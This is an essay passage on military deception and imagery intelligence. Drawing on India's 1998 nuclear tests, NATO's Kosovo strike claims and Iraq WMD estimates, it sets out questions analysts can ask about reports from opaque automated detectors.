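### India's nuclear tests

India tested nuclear weapons at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on May 11 and 13, 1998. An American official told Gertz (1998), in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, "We had zero warning." According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, satellites had collected images that could have given early warning, but nobody analyzed them in time.

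*India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998), an Associated Press report, says that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert late on Sunday night, when the first clear signs of a nuclear test appeared, because recent pictures of the test range had shown nothing unusual. India tested on Monday. Keeping evidence out of the earlier pictures had therefore also lowered the priority of the later ones. An intelligence service whose analysts look only at the images its detector flags would be vulnerable in the same way.

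The Indians hid mainly by doing little that a satellite could see. An Indian source told The Week (2018) that one can compute when a satellite will pass over a region, and that the essential precautions were secrecy and minimal activity at the site. Summer conditions may also have helped. Geospatial World, a trade magazine, describes summer dust that hides the desert for days and quickly wipes out tire tracks. Daytime heat of up to 50 degrees Celsius also makes it hard for infrared sensors to pick out warm equipment, whereas even modest activity stands out on a cold winter night.

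American satellites had caught India preparing a test at the same site in the winter of 1995. American newspapers reported the preparations that December, and American diplomats used satellite evidence to press India not to go ahead. The National Security Archive says that India learned from this and earlier episodes and concealed its work far better in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a New York Times report that the United States may have helped India hide its activity. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, also begins with the 1995 preparations and credits Indian intelligence with deceiving its American counterpart.

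The disclosures probably helped India, but nobody can say how much. India would have learned something just from being caught. It could have worked out the satellites' timetable without American help, and seasonal dust and heat favored concealment during the tests. The analysts' inattention was a separate cause. Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive, quoted by the Indian newspaper DNA, blames both insufficient American attention to the issue and India's success in keeping the secret.

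The episode does illustrate how explaining a detection can help the enemy hide. Suppose a government accuses the missile brigade of moving launchers and publishes a satellite image with a box around one of them. The brigade learns that someone found that launcher on that day. If the government adds a heatmap that highlights the missile tube, the brigade also learns what to cover next time. This is better information than a camouflage designer can get from a substitute model, because it comes from the detector the brigade has to fool. Governments sometimes have to reveal evidence to be believed, but they can often withhold the explanation of the detector's output and show other evidence instead.

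No interpreter had reported anything in the days before the test, so questioning one would not have helped. A useful question would have been how different the pictures would look if India were hiding preparations for a test. If they would have looked almost the same, the lack of reports was no reason to relax.

### Tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, partly to stop Serb forces in Kosovo. Shortly afterward, General Henry Shelton, the senior American officer, said the bombing had destroyed around 120 tanks, about 220 armored personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing* contrasts those figures with a US Air Force document obtained by Newsweek, which listed only 14 tanks as verifiably destroyed. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reports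 that the document listed 58 accurate strikes overall, while NATO had "confirmed" 744.

The Serbs used decoys in Kosovo. A NATO pilot whose account was published by NDU Press (2019) saw them multiply as the war went on and draw aircrews' attention and bombs, much as decoy drones now draw interceptors in Ukraine. The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*, a report from the ground in June 1999, mentions fake guns and painted roads.

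NATO sent a team to find out what its aircraft had hit. According to The Independent, 35 experts visited 429 locations in July 1999 and interviewed witnesses. NATO's review covered 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, with these results:

| Result | Strikes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle confirmed on site | 26 | 14% |
| Supported by several sources | 67 | 37% |
| Duplicate of another report | 19 | 10% |
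| Impossible to confirm | 60 | 33% |
| Decoy | 9 | 5% |

NATO counted the top two rows as successes, 93 in all, while critics counted wrecks. Newsweek's 14 tanks and NATO's 26 confirmed kills may well describe the same finds, because the larger figure also includes self-propelled guns. The two sides therefore agreed fairly closely about what the team had found on the ground, but disagreed about the 67 strikes that rested on other evidence.

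NATO explained the missing wrecks by saying that armies clean up a battlefield. General John Corley, who led the assessment, said the Serbs had moved heavy equipment to strip it for parts or repair it. That is plausible, and the North Vietnamese had done much the same with their trucks. The Serbs' own figures were also wrong in at least one respect. General Nebojša Pavković said his army had lost seven tanks, half the number the Air Force document counted as verified.

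Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* identifies the "suppressed" document as a working draft dated August 3, 1999, by the group that examined mobile targets. The same magazine's *True Blue* (2000) argues that the draft held the findings of only one part of the assessment team, and that the full study was honest and detailed. It drew on 200 people from several nations and services, and the magazine considers its standards tougher than those for the 1991 Gulf War. Both articles defend the service the magazine covers, so they are not neutral, but a count of surviving wrecks clearly gives only a minimum for the number destroyed.

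A letter to the same magazine disputes the defense. It says that one headquarters had considered 124 of the 181 tank claims plausible while another analysis center had settled on 110, and that late in the process reviewers reclassified 16 strikes from repeat hits to separate kills. It also points out that of the 956 munitions used against tanks, 27 were laser-guided bombs, 13 were guided missiles and the other 916 were unguided. The accuracy of guided weapons is therefore weak evidence for most of the claims. The letter also quotes the assessment team's warning that crews had probably misidentified some vehicles from the air, including civilian ones.

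The nine decoys are also a minimum. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had hit decoys, the total would be 69, or 38 percent of the claims. That is very unlikely, but the table does not rule it out. Some of the 67 strikes supported by several sources could also have hit decoys, depending on what the sources were. For example, a cockpit video and a satellite photograph might agree because both showed the same tank-shaped decoy.

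Here the team could question the people who had made the claims. The pilot who wrote for NDU Press gave the team a detailed description of each vehicle and gun he had attacked. The team could use such descriptions to decide where to go and what to look for, but a pilot fooled by a decoy would have described a tank. The Serb withdrawal had given the team access to the battlefield, but it could determine what a pilot had attacked only where it found the object.

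### Chemical weapons in Iraq

In the first three cases the Americans underestimated how much the target was hiding or faking, but in Iraq they overestimated it. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. The WMD Commission, which the president appointed to investigate, reports that postwar searches found no substantial stockpiles and no credible indications that production had resumed after 1991.

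Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, so analysts had good reason to expect concealment. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes a 1999 American assessment that there was no direct evidence Iraq had used the previous months to rebuild its programs, but that "given its past behavior, this type of activity must be regarded as likely". Past behavior is legitimate evidence, but analysts go wrong when they also use it to explain away every search that finds nothing.

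Expecting concealment makes an empty search weaker evidence that a weapons program does not exist. If *p* is the chance of finding nothing when the program exists, and *q* is the chance of finding nothing when it does not, an empty search multiplies the odds that the program exists by *p* ÷ *q*. If Iraq hides its program well, *p* might be 0.9. If there is no program and nothing else that looks like one, *q* is 1. An analyst who starts out 60 percent sure that the program exists should then be 57 percent sure after one empty search and 34 percent sure after ten, provided the searches are independent. If one hiding method defeats them all, ten empty searches should lower the analyst's confidence little more than one would. Even if concealment is perfect and *p* is 1, an empty search leaves the odds unchanged and does not raise them.

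An empty search can be evidence that a program exists only if an innocent site is more likely to look suspicious than a guilty one. That could happen if the guilty side cleaned up so thoroughly that it also removed the signs of ordinary activity. But to conclude this, analysts would need to know what innocent sites normally look like.

The evidence analysts did have was largely satellite images of trucks. OnTheIssues reprints the commission's finding that they relied too heavily on ambiguous signs in the images, particularly "Samarra-type" trucks, which they took to mean that Iraq had resumed its chemical weapons program. Musings on Iraq (2018), a blog on Iraqi affairs, describes how this inference grew. Images of an ammunition dump at Musayyib showed freshly graded soil and a truck that could have been a decontamination vehicle. Grading is common around ammunition, but analysts thought the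 Iraqis might be removing traces of spilled chemicals. A similar truck appeared at a second site.

No other reports linked either place to chemical weapons. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, whose specialists interpreted satellite images for the other agencies, said that the vehicle might have nothing to do with them. An ammunition dump has innocent uses for a tanker truck, such as keeping water ready for a fire. The interpreters offered another explanation, as one would want from someone who can answer questions. The official estimate still stated that Iraq was producing mustard gas, sarin and other agents.

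The mistake lay in what people thought the trucks meant, so a good detector would not have prevented it. A model trained to find Samarra-type trucks could have located every one of them, with well-calibrated scores and a heatmap centered on the tank, and each report would have been correct.

The commission also found that analysts saw more activity in imagery of suspected sites and concluded that Iraq was doing more, without realizing that the satellites had been taking more pictures. If a tanker visits a depot one day in ten, an analyst who gets ten pictures a month, each on a different day, will see it about once. With thirty pictures, the analyst will see it about three times, even though nothing at the depot has changed. Dividing sightings by pictures corrects for this, giving about 10 percent in both cases.

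Analysts can easily mistake a rise in detections for a rise in enemy activity, because every new satellite adds images and therefore detections. An analyst who sees only the detections cannot calculate how many there were per image searched. The service has to record every image the software searched, including those in which it found nothing, and how much of each was free of cloud. These records also help analysts catch decoys, since a rise in reports is one of the few signs of them.

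Interpreters and collectors could have discussed all this before the war. The commission faults collectors for not adequately explaining the limits of their imagery and analysts for not understanding those limits. Analysts needed to ask how many pictures the apparent increase was based on, which did not require access to a hidden calculation.

### Questions to ask about a suspicious report

Analysts have drawn a fairly stable set of questions from cases like these. Intelligence training usually puts them in four groups: the opponent's motive, opportunity and means; his past practice; how easily he can manipulate the source; and how well the evidence fits together. Most of the questions concern the opponent and the scene, so an analyst can still ask them when a report comes from an opaque detector.

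| Question | Evidence an analyst can use | Must he open the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the opponent have a motive and the means to deceive? | His aims, past deceptions, purchases of decoys or nets | No |
| Does he control the channel? | Who could change the scene, the image file or the training data | No, except to look for tampering with the model itself |
| What does he know about the sensor? | Satellite timetables, leaks, earlier disclosures, his behavior between passes | Partly: testing shows weak points, but may miss some |
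| Is anything slightly wrong? | Shadows, spacing, tracks, totals that do not add up | Not for oddities in the scene or the totals; yes for odd reasons behind a score |
| What else should be visible if this is real? | Fuel, guards, radio traffic, wear on the ground | No |

Motive and means are the easiest to establish and the least informative about a particular report. The missile brigade always wants to protect its launchers, and it can buy dummies. That justifies a higher starting estimate of the chance that any reported launcher is a decoy, but it doesn't help analysts tell which ones are. Iraq had a motive to hide weapons and had hidden them before, but the weapons it was suspected of hiding were not there.

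An analyst can choose a second source by considering how much control the enemy has over what it shows. North Vietnam controlled what happened around a sensor in the jungle but could not control American estimates of its truck imports, so those estimates were worth comparing with the claimed truck kills. The brigade controls its garrison and the appearance of everything parked there. It has less control over a fuel supplier's deliveries or what its soldiers say in town, so evidence from either is worth more than another picture of the same vehicle.

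An analyst can test whether an opponent knows when it is being watched by comparing images taken at predictable and unpredictable times. Suppose a brigade's launchers are in the open in nine of ten images from a satellite with a published orbit, but in only one of ten taken at times the brigade could not predict. The brigade is probably staging something, and the analyst can discover this from the dates of the detections without knowing how the detector works. He should then give less weight to whatever he sees on the scheduled passes, though he still would not know whether the launchers were dummies or real ones put on show.

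Incongruities can appear in a single image or in the totals. A person may notice that a vehicle's shadow is too short, even though a detector gave the vehicle a confidence score of 0.97. Totals are easier to check when there is little time for each image. If factory records and past inspections indicate that a brigade owns no more than 12 launchers, and the software reports 46 in one morning, at least 34 of the reports are wrong, though the analyst does not yet know which. The claims from Laos failed this kind of check, and people outside the Air Force took the failure more seriously than the Air Force did.

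An opaque detector hides one kind of incongruity from analysts. It may have reported the right object for a strange reason, such as the concrete underneath the object. To catch this, analysts depend on standing warnings from the people who tested the detector.

The question of what else should be visible is probably the most useful, because each additional sign takes a deceiver more work to fake. In the earlier invented example, the brigade had hidden ten launchers and set out nine decoys, so 39 percent of reports were right. Suppose analysts know from confirmed cases that fresh tracks appear beside 70 percent of the real launchers that the detector reports and beside 20 percent of its false reports. Finding tracks then multiplies the odds that a report is right by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5 and raises the chance of a real launcher to about 70 percent. Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.8 =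 0.375 and lowers the chance to about 20 percent.

The brigade can learn to fake tracks by driving a truck around its dummies. The 20 percent figure would then rise, and tracks would become weaker evidence, just as the detector's reports did. Analysts therefore have to keep updating these figures from confirmed cases.

The Iraqi case suggests that an analyst should write down, before ordering the next image, which results would make him more suspicious and which would make him less so. Otherwise he may take missing tracks as proof of a dummy and clear tracks as proof of an elaborate dummy, in which case he would grow more suspicious whatever he found and learn nothing from the image. Writing this down also protects an analyst who trusts the detector too much, since he could just as easily explain missing tracks by rain.

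Reviewers of the Chinese missile search spent about a second on each candidate, which is too little time to ask any of these questions. A service would have to reserve them for samples or for reports on which something important depends, except for the questions about timing and totals, which ordinary software can apply to thousands of detections at once.

### Cases that never reach the history books

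These four cases are a poor sample of deceptions. They are famous, they all embarrassed the United States, and in each of them something unusual revealed part of the truth. India announced its tests, NATO's team inspected the ground in Kosovo, American searchers could search Iraq freely, and North Vietnam sent an army into the open. A deception that nothing exposes, such as a brigade keeping half its launchers under nets through twenty years of peace, may never appear in any official history.

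Failed deceptions can disappear as well. If an interpreter sees at once that a tank is made of plywood, he may write a line in a report that stays classified, or nothing at all. The share of successes among the deceptions we know about depends on both kinds of loss:

recorded success rate = *sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*),

where *s* is the true share of deceptions that succeed, *a* is the share of successes that eventually become known, and *b* is the share of failures that someone records. Suppose 60 percent of deceptions really succeed and people record 10 percent of the failures. If 20 percent of the successes come to light, history will show a success rate of 75 percent. If only 5 percent do, it will show 43 percent. Nobody knows *a* or *b*, so counting historical cases cannot tell a service how often it is being fooled.

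The cases are more useful for showing how a deception can work than for estimating how often it does. A single example can show that a fire can pass for a destroyed truck, or that a lack of alarming pictures can lead analysts to stop looking. Some of the details are doubtful, however. The stories of animals and urine on the trail come without figures. Many accounts of India's methods date from the excitement after the tests or from interviews long afterward, and both sides in the Kosovo dispute had reputations to defend.

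Questioning people did little in these cases, but it is also risky to conclude that it is useless. When an interpreter's explanation prevents a mistake, there is usually no commission of inquiry or book about it. The imagery agency's doubts about the Samarra-type trucks in Iraq, which its colleagues did not listen to, are on record mainly because the estimate turned out to be wrong. The cases show that people who could explain themselves were sometimes deceived anyway, but not how many other deceptions questioning exposed.

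These cases also do not show how opaque detectors would have performed in them. A modern model searching every picture of Pokhran might have flagged new vehicles on that Sunday night while the India analysts were off duty, or it might equally have missed everything under the May dust because it had been trained on winter images. Igloo White is closest to the current problem because machines screened far more signals than people could follow and its analysts never saw the trucks. But a monitor who doubted a signal could sometimes turn on a microphone and listen to the road.
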